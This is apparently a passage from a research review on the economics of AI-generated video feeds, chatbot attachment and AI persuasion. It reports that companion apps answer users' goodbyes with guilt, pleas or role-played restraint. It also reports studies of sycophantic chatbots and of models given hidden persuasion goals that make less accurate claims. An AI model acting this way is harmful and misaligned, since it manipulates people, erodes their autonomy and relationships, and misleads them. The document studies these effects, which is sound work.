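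AI-generated clips also appear outside dedicated apps. José Marichal, a political scientist at California Lutheran University, told O'Brien in October 2025 that his feeds on TikTok and other sites were already full of them, including fake reports of natural disasters and doorbell-camera footage of a house cat riding a wild animal. He thought they attracted viewers because they were implausible but looked realistic. His experience can't be used to estimate how common such clips are in other people's feeds, particularly since recommender systems may show him more of them because he watches them.

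Any percentage also depends on whether the researcher counts uploads, views or viewing time. Suppose AI-generated clips make up 30% of uploads, but the recommender system gives them only 10% of views. If viewers watch an AI clip for five seconds on average and a human-made one for 15, AI clips account for less than 4% of viewing time. The upload figure alone would then overstate how much AI video people watch.

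For premise 2, it is useful to compare AI clips' share of views with their share of viewing time. If AI clips held people longer than human-made clips of similar length on similar subjects, their share of viewing time would exceed their share of views. Platforms have these records, but outsiders would first have to identify which clips are AI-made. Asking viewers is a poor way to do this because they can be confident and wrong. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports that overconfidence in spotting AI-made video was associated with people's intentions to share it.

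View counts are especially hard to interpret for young children. A channel can collect millions of views because autoplay continues after a parent has left the room. The usual definition of compulsive use also barely applies, because it depends on the person's own wish to cut down, and a four-year-old cannot report having meant to stop after ten minutes. Researchers would need other measures, such as how often a session outlasts the limit a parent set, or how hard the session is to end.

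### The cost of a clip for every viewer

On both Sora and Vibes, the order of the clips was personal but the clips themselves were not. A feed that made each clip for one viewer would have a much stronger claim to being a new kind of product, and it would also cost far more to run. The cost of generating an hour of viewing is:

cost per viewer-hour = price per second × 3,600 ÷ average number of viewers per clip

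In March 2026, Google's cheapest video model, Veo 3.1 Lite, cost $0.05 a second at its lower resolution, according to The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*. At that price, generating an hour of video for one viewer costs 0.05 × 3,600 = $180. If the viewer swipes away halfway through each clip, an hour of viewing costs $360.

Feeds earn very little by comparison. Ben Solomon, writing for the e-commerce company Ecomhunt, quotes estimates from the research firm eMarketer that Meta earned $0.93 for each hour people spent on Facebook and Instagram, TikTok $0.16 and YouTube $0.13. The estimates are undated and may be several years old, but a rough check gives similar amounts. Instagram earns $223 a year from each American user and TikTok $109, according to The Keyword's *Instagram will surpass Facebook as the top U.S. social ad platform*. At the daily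 averages of 70 and 95 minutes given earlier, that is about $0.52 an hour for Instagram and $0.19 for TikTok.

Dividing the cost of an hour by the revenue from an hour gives the average number of people who would have to watch each clip in full before advertising covered the cost of making it:

| Google's price per second | Cost of an hour | Viewers needed at $0.93 an hour | Viewers needed at $0.16 an hour |
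|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (Lite, 720p) | $180 | 194 | 1,125 |
| $0.08 (Lite, 1080p) | $288 | 310 | 1,800 |
| $0.10 (Fast, 720p, from April) | $360 | 387 | 2,250 |
| $0.40 (standard, 720p or 1080p) | $1,440 | 1,548 | 9,000 |

These are retail prices, and a company running its own model would pay less. Revenue per hour has probably also risen. According to EMARKETER's *Social media's audience share continues to be at odds*, social platforms' share of US advertising spending rose from 20% in 2022 to nearly 30%, while their share of media time rose only from 11% to 12.5%. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the retail price and revenue had doubled, an hour of unique video would cost Meta $18 and earn it less than $2.

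Prices are falling, though. Google cut the price of Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p from $0.15 to $0.10 a second in April 2026. Starting from $0.05 a second, the price would have to halve seven to eight times to match Meta's revenue per hour, and about ten times to match TikTok's. Unique video would break even on Meta's platforms in about eight years if the price halved every year, or about four if it halved every six months. It could break even sooner with people willing to pay for a subscription.

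Speed is a separate obstacle. Sacra estimates that a ten-second Sora clip took about 40 minutes of processing time on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs these models. At that rate, a company would need around 240 processors working at once to keep up with one viewer. It could prepare clips in advance, but they could not reflect what the viewer had just watched or skipped.

Generating video for small audiences is already affordable. If 2,000 people watch each clip, an hour of viewing costs 9 cents to generate, less than TikTok earned per hour even on the older estimate. A platform could therefore generate videos that no human creator finds worthwhile to make, such as daily clips about restoring one model of tractor. In the earlier example of five groups with different favourite subjects, this would help a viewer whose subject had run out of good clips. It would add little for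 someone whose favourite subject, such as football, already has plenty of them, and personal video would face the same limit even if it were free.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how long people choose to watch AI-made and human-made videos, or how well they control their viewing. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), participants watched a fixed number of five-second real and AI-generated clips, so they could not stop early or keep watching. *Sure Enough to Share?* used 21 pairs of AI-made and human-made videos matched by topic and scene, which helps make the comparison fair. However, its questions were about each clip's source and about sharing, and 42 short clips would last only minutes in a feed.

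A suitable trial would randomly assign volunteers to one of four feeds:

- clips made by people;
- AI-made clips on the same subjects, shared among all viewers;
- AI-made clips generated for that participant;
- AI-made clips generated for a different participant.

Comparing the human-made feed with the shared AI feed, under the same recommender system, would test whether AI-made clips keep people watching longer. Comparing clips made for the participant with clips made for a stranger would isolate the effect of personal tailoring, because both groups would watch equally new output from the same model. Half the people in each group should be told which clips are AI-made, since knowing this might itself put viewers off.

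A short version could take place in a laboratory. For *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), 84 people watched YouTube Shorts, as many or as few as they liked, for up to 30 minutes in a room with partitions, cushions and blankets, while an app counted the clips. The researchers were testing ways to interrupt scrolling, but the set-up would suit this question too. It would need more people. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is:

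people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (standardised difference)²

Detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group. With 21 per group, as in that study, only effects of almost 0.9 or larger can be reliably detected. At $0.05 a second, half an hour of personal video costs $90, so clips for 400 people would cost $36,000 if everyone watched them to the end. The same clips could be reused for the group watching a stranger's clips.

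A laboratory session can't separate lasting appeal from novelty, and Sora lost most of its users within a month. A second stage should therefore run for at least two months on people's own phones. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a field study is practical. For seven days, its software detected when 104 people were scrolling continuously on four short-video platforms and responded with a pop-up or with gradually increasing visual or vibrating interruptions. Personal clips would cost about $5,000 per participant for half an hour a day over eight weeks, but comparing the human-made and shared AI feeds would be cheap.

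Each morning, participants would state how long they wanted to watch that day. The app would record how long they watched, and everyone would receive the kind of voluntary time limit that Allcott and colleagues offered. Suppose people with the human-made feed want to watch for 30 minutes and watch for 40, while those with the AI feed watch for 50. If the AI group had wanted to watch for 50 minutes, the clips are simply more enjoyable, and premise 2 gains little support. If they had wanted to watch for only 30, they exceeded their goal by 20 minutes instead of 10, and AI-made video has weakened their control.

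## Attachment to chatbots and companion apps

The evidence on chatbot conversations is better than the evidence on AI-made video, because several thousand people have talked to chatbots for weeks while researchers varied how the chatbots behaved. These trials test part of Premise 2's prediction that replies written for one person will make a product more compelling.

### What conversation adds to a feed

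A chatbot replies to what the user has just written, whereas a clip in a feed is the same whatever the viewer is going through. The chatbot is available at any hour and for as long as the user likes, and it can play whatever part the user wants, such as a therapist, a lover or a film character. It may also remember earlier conversations, and its replies tend to be agreeable.

Agreeable chatbots can provide emotional support that people usually seek from each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 228 American adults described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support from either someone close to them or a chatbot. They valued understanding and care far more from the person (by 0.77 standard deviations), but valued practical information about equally from both.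 Another 391 people then discussed a problem with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to support the user's views and one kept neutral. The supportive version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support but no higher for information.

A chatbot's actual memory of a user may matter less than the impression that it remembers them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long British trial in which a warm manner made a chatbot seem 13 points more personalised on a 100-point scale, even when it had no record of earlier conversations. Actual memory had little effect on how much people liked the chatbot, much as in the DeepMind trial.

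People also become attached to AI outside companion apps. A third of the 2,028 British adults in the same trial had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Three types of dependence

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people who feel addicted to chatbots describe their addiction. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and kept 334 in which users described their own addictive use. Three coders sorted these accounts by type of addiction, symptoms and "hook", the main reason the user kept coming back.

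In escapist role-play, the user becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and may come to prefer them to real life. One user spent whole days writing prompts and reading about the resulting characters, and neglected schoolwork. A pseudosocial companion is a chatbot that the user has become attached to as if it were a friend, partner or relative. An epistemic rabbit hole is compulsive questioning, in which each answer prompts another question and the user feels productive while neglecting other things.

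| Type | Accounts | Hook | Accounts with this hook | Share of the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist role-play | 125 | Contact with admired characters or celebrities | 30 | 24% |
| | | Escape from real life | 22 | 18% |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | An intimate relationship | 33 | 38% |
| | | Free therapy | 5 | 6% |
| | | Knowing that an AI cannot be hurt | 3 | 3% |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Looking for information | 6 | 46% |

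The percentages are based on the assumption that every account with a given hook belongs to the type beside it. They are rough because the six hooks cover only 99 of the 334 accounts, and 110 accounts have no assigned type. The 46% for rabbit holes is based on six posts.

Shen and colleagues argue that all three types depend on the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. A role-player can request a story and change the plot halfway through, whereas a reader of fan fiction has to find one that somebody else chose to write. This is the advantage of generated content described in premise 2, and here users themselves describe it as part of the attraction.

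Of the 197 accounts that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with work, study or other duties, and 23% failed attempts to cut down. These reports partly address critics' objection that there is no evidence of impairment. But the symptoms are self-reported, and people who post about addiction are not typical users, so the accounts can't show how common any type is, even among people with a problem. They do suggest that research on artificial friends and lovers may overlook a large group who are addicted to stories.

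The types may also call for different remedies. Deleting the app or otherwise trying to break the habit helped in 13 accounts and failed in 15. Replacing the chatbot with hobbies, or with similar activities such as writing stories, helped in 18 of 19 role-play accounts. Among users who rated making real connections, it helped all four with a pseudosocial companion and none of the three role-players. These numbers are too small to base advice on, but the remedies could be tested in a trial.

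### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps can also send messages to keep a user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

Five of the apps responded to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or a role-played refusal to let them leave. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never responded this way.

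These replies may not be deliberate. A language model playing a possessive character may write a possessive farewell even if nobody at the company asked for one. Chai had the lowest rate of these replies among the five, although it had earlier published its method of choosing replies that keep people talking. But companies clearly wrote some messages themselves. Shen and colleagues quote one that Character.ai showed to people deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

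To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint of something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
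| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. In time, the largest gain was 82 seconds.

People did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, a chatbot's hint that it had more to say raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, so its effect did not depend on a bond. With the more forceful replies, anger was linked to more messages and words but not more time, as if people were sending quick retorts. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Users repeated that they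 were leaving in 75% of them and were polite in 43%. One user kept reassuring the chatbot while trying to leave.

The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on time. People saw a randomly assigned reply, but their feelings about it were not randomized, and they rated those feelings only after the conversation had ended. The polite goodbye also closed the conversation, while most of the other replies left something to respond to, so a harmless question might have kept people for a while too.

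Participants sent the farewell because the experiment required it, so those who stayed may not have wanted to leave. This makes the result weaker evidence of lost self-control than it first appears.

A rough calculation suggests that such replies add little to total use. Users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the real conversations examined from three chatbots. If 15% of conversations include a goodbye, 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each such reply adds 44 seconds (the average gain in the table), they add an average of 0.15 × 0.37 × 44 ≈ 2.4 seconds per conversation. The figure would be higher for heavy users, who said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations.

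Companies also have a reason to avoid the cruder tactics. When 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it, replies that tried to restrain the user or pleaded with them made people much more inclined to give up the app. The replies that kept people chatting longest, which hinted that the chatbot had more to say, did not have this effect.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

The effects of chatbot use over weeks matter more than a few extra minutes at the end of a chat. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants chose how much time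 to spend beyond the daily minimum.

In the best-known result, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start, so the result isn't explained by heavy users having been lonelier all along. But events during the month could still explain it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

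The random assignment provides firmer evidence about use. People assigned the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Using the expressive voice instead of text increased use by about 40%, although part of the increase may be because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it.

Comparisons of well-being between the formats are harder to interpret. For the same amount of time spent, both voice groups scored slightly better than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. But the format also affected how long people talked. Five minutes a day was more than most people in the text group spent, but less than most people in the expressive voice group spent. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time therefore means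 comparing different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

The results on conversation topics have the same problem. With time held equal, people assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier afterwards than those who could discuss anything, but also slightly less dependent. Among people who spent longer with ChatGPT, impersonal conversations were more strongly linked to dependence. If that result holds up, warnings only about artificial intimacy would miss people who come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions.

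Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so either change could be due to the season. Dependence was low when first measured after a week of use, at 1.45 on the scale from 1 to 5. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of five minutes a day, far less than the 80 minutes that Character.ai reports, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use chatbots that much.

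### Wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot acted as though it wanted a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. Adding more of it made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B warmer, so that it joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the friendship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The 2,028 participants each received one of five settings and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered past conversations.

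The trial tests the theory of addiction introduced earlier, in which people's desire for something grows while their enjoyment of it stays the same or falls. The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the model, and wanting mainly by how sad participants felt when conversations ended.

| Rating out of 100 | Warm minus cold settings | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
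| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Steady |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm settings |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with warm settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

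Warmth made the model more appealing at first, but the appeal faded while the sadness grew. Because the settings were assigned at random, the differences between warm and cold models can be attributed to warmth. The differences were largest at a moderate setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the warmest setting put people off. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, closer to the most appealing setting than to any other they tested.

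The evidence that wanting and liking diverge is weaker than the table suggests. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people often feel a little sad when something ends. The faster rise with warm settings was only just statistically significant. The measure also differs from the one in the TikTok experiments, where people had to work for time on an app.

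Individual results were consistent with this. The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness rose while their liking fell. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were independent, 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The actual figure was lower, so for most people wanting and liking still tended to move together.

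The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. Compared with cold settings, warm settings produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when combined with emotional conversations. These are cases of a statistical pattern, not of compulsive use. Participants had to talk to the model every weekday, so the trial could not show whether warmth would make people return more often, by choice or against their wishes.

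On one measure, participants could choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. They did randomly assign the warm and cold settings, and found no clear overall difference between them.

Talking to a warm chatbot for a month did not measurably help or harm people's mental health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed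 the same. If that comparison is fair, talking about feelings didn't harm people, but they might have gained more by talking about something else.

### Flattering advice and other people

A chatbot that sides with its user may also affect how the user gets on with others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then tested how such replies affected 2,405 people in three experiments.

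In the most realistic experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. Half used a sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, this half felt about 25% more strongly that they had been in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in the experiments where people judged invented disputes. In those, neither telling people that the advice came from an AI nor giving it a machine-like tone weakened its effect.

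In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, even though these replies made them less willing to make up after a quarrel. This fits premises 1 and 2, since a company that followed its users' ratings would choose the version that left them more convinced they were right and less conciliatory. However, the study measured stated intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether the quarrels lasted longer.

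In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many of which involved an unwise plan, such as neglecting sleep or cutting off a friend. The researchers chose these topics because flattery could do the most harm there, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

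People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people. They were only slightly more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family than to the chatbot, and this gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. These differences appeared even though the chatbot kept no memory of a conversation after it ended.

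The researchers suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A one-off experiment with 592 people supports this. After talking to the sycophantic version of the chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to discuss it further. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

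The three-week result warrants caution. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the researchers had registered it in advance. Three of the trial's four main outcomes showed no clear effect: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and a flattering view of oneself. The 0.19-point gap is also between users of two chatbots, so it does not by itself show that flattered users became less satisfied than people who used no chatbot.

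Letting users choose a chatbot's style may not help much. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

### Relief from loneliness

Chatbots also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues report that in their earlier research, conversations with AI companions relieved loneliness because people felt heard. *The adaptive ecological trap* (Gong and Li, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety among adolescents and young adults by 0.35 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. Some of the Reddit users also credited a chatbot with helping them through trauma or persuading them to see a doctor.

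The size of the apparent benefit depends on what the chatbot is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student reported a drop in loneliness. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and 404 Media reports a change of around 2% in both groups.

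Without a journal group in that trial, even a small drop in loneliness among chatbot users might have looked like a benefit of the chatbot, but new students may become less lonely anyway as they settle in. The students who texted each other had been given a willing partner in the same situation, which many lonely people don't have. For a housebound widower with no one to text, the comparison between the chatbot and the journal is more relevant, though a trial on first-year students may not predict his result.

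Chatbots can also make people feel better in the moment without any lasting benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this effect shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their mental health. A product can be worth using for a pleasant half-hour, as a novel is, even if it doesn't improve mental health. It becomes a problem if people use it in place of something that would have helped more.

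### Do lonely people seek out chatbots?

Defenders of companion apps can reply that loneliness leads people to chatbots, rather than chatbots making people lonely. This alone could produce a large gap in loneliness between heavy users and everyone else. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of the other 800. There would then be 80 heavy users who are lonely and 80 who are not. Half of all heavy users would be lonely, compared with 14% of the remaining 840 people, even if chatbots never made anyone lonelier.

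Several findings support this reply. Among the Chinese adolescents described earlier, poor mental health came before dependence on AI rather than after it. Loneliness was a common theme in the Reddit accounts of pseudosocial companions, and one user had turned to a chatbot after moving away and spending years without kind company. Kirk's trial is the strongest evidence. If warm chatbots made people much lonelier within a month, the randomly assigned groups should have differed in loneliness by then, but they did not.

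The influence could run both ways. Gong and Li interviewed 38 Chinese secondary school pupils who showed signs of dependence on AI and concluded that many were caught in a loop. An unmet need, such as a lack of friends or help with schoolwork, led them to AI. Relying on it then seemed to weaken the skills they needed to meet that need themselves, which made the need greater. This account is plausible, but the pupils were reconstructing the order of events from memory. Teachers had also nominated them because they relied on AI, so the sample would have excluded pupils who used it through a bad year and then lost interest.

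However, prior loneliness can't explain differences between randomly assigned groups. Warmer chatbots left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship, and flattering ones made them more inclined to seek advice from AI. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards AI advice was no stronger among people with weaker social networks. Loneliness may largely explain who becomes a heavy user, but the way a chatbot talks also affects how attached people become, including people who weren't especially lonely.

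## From changing opinions to changing behaviour

In several of the chatbot trials, a conversation changed what people said they would do, such as apologise after a quarrel, but Premise 3 is about what people actually do. Separating ordinary argument from the kinds of influence that worry critics makes that premise easier to assess.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, as defined earlier, covers both a sound argument and a confidence trick. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the message works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception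 is manipulation that creates a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it relies on threats or other pressure that a person can't realistically resist.

These definitions concern the method, not the result. A lie that gets a sick person to see a doctor is still manipulation, and honest advice can do harm if the adviser doesn't know about the person's allergy. Many conversations mix the two methods, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise but also shames clients about their bodies.

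A true but frightening message may or may not be manipulative. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain could be a heart attack, his fear fits the danger and helps him decide well. A chatbot selling a food supplement might dwell on a real but one-in-a-million side effect of a rival product until it seems likely. Every sentence would be accurate, but the fear would be out of proportion to the risk. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes an influential account that covers the supplement case. On that account, manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is inappropriate.

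Flattery by chatbots raises the question of whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charming someone into wanting to please you among the tactics that people commonly call manipulative. But a sycophantic chatbot may have no intentions, and its developers may not have wanted it to flatter anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they define manipulative outputs by their likely influence and the means they use. Under their definition, praise that leads someone to overrate a bad plan can be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be.

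The hardest case to classify is a chatbot that hides its aim but says only true things. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, although nagging and guilt trips are obvious to their target and still seem manipulative. Others say the intention must be hidden, which would make this chatbot manipulative. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, its arguments could still be rational persuasion. However, a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial has a false belief that matters, because someone who knew its aim would ask which facts it had left out. Several of the experiments below gave chatbots hidden aims, so their results reflect both honest argument and concealment.

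### What changes opinions

On average, AI is about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The AI was more persuasive than human communicators by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. This figure measures the difference between AI and human persuasion, so it can be close to zero even when both change people's opinions. If an appeal written by a person and one written by an AI each shift opinion by eight points, the difference is zero.

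Results varied widely between the studies. The models they used, from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, are all now well behind the best available. Only one of the 12 comparisons measured behaviour, by recording how often people taking a quiz went along with the persuader.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how far 19 language models could shift the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the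 original effect remained.

Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points, about a twentieth of that 8.3-point effect, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This agrees with most earlier tests of personalised messages.

Choosing among drafts helped more, at least for weaker models. The researchers adapted the method Chai had used to keep people talking. The chatbot generated at least 12 drafts of each reply, and a reward model selected the one it predicted would do most to change the person's mind. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, compared with 0.6 points for commercial models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models.

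Telling a model to supply information raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Few people could check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, so they may be persuaded partly by false claims while thinking they are responding to evidence.

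### Petitions and donations

The same research group then tested whether conversations lead people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments, and some people took part in both. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

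Most participants then talked to a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations averaged about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

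| Act | Effect in first experiment | Effect in second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing study funds to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks in a dull fundraising task, out of 100 | +2.3 | – |

The conversations clearly changed behaviour, but the effects on money and effort were modest. Participants gave the sponsoring organisation only 8 pence more of their own bonus on average. The increase in clicks came partly from the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it.

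Changes in opinion did not predict changes in behaviour. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither figure differs detectably from zero, but with so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to explain. These results show that opinion is an unreliable guide to behaviour, but they do not show that the two are unrelated.

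Among the individual strategies, providing facts about the issue was one of the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Models that could combine all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

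Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. So the models mostly got people to act on views they already held. For example, a woman who has disliked factory farming for years may already agree with a petition against it, but never have signed anything until a chatbot asked her to.

The control group did not discuss the petition, so the measured effect includes any effect of spending seven minutes on the subject. A leaflet or a human canvasser might have achieved part of it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their effects match or exceed those of many earlier experiments with canvassing and direct messages, though the circumstances of those experiments varied widely. They also paid people to talk to the chatbot, and many would have closed the chat outside a study.

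### Investments, supplements and a lottery prize

The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. It randomly assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either to read one-sided information cards or to talk to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, while others were told not to deceive.

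Conversations were better than the cards at getting people to sign a political petition and to stake a small bonus on an investment strategy. They did not clearly increase donations to a political organisation or spending on a food supplement. The organisations, investments and supplements were invented, but participants believed they were real. The cards were also one-sided, so the differences suggest that conversation can influence some actions more than reading a biased case does.

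In the political conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies when told to, and in 9% when given only the hidden goal, but the two versions changed people's behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because people noticed them, or because the model used them more often with people who were resisting. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how much a chatbot will influence people.

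A chatbot may have less influence on behaviour when it isn't instructed to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after discussing it with an AI or a human adviser. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did with the money. The AI had instructions to advise on the decision, not to argue for a donation, but the amount at stake was also much larger than the bonuses in the other studies. Either difference could explain the result.

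### Following personal advice

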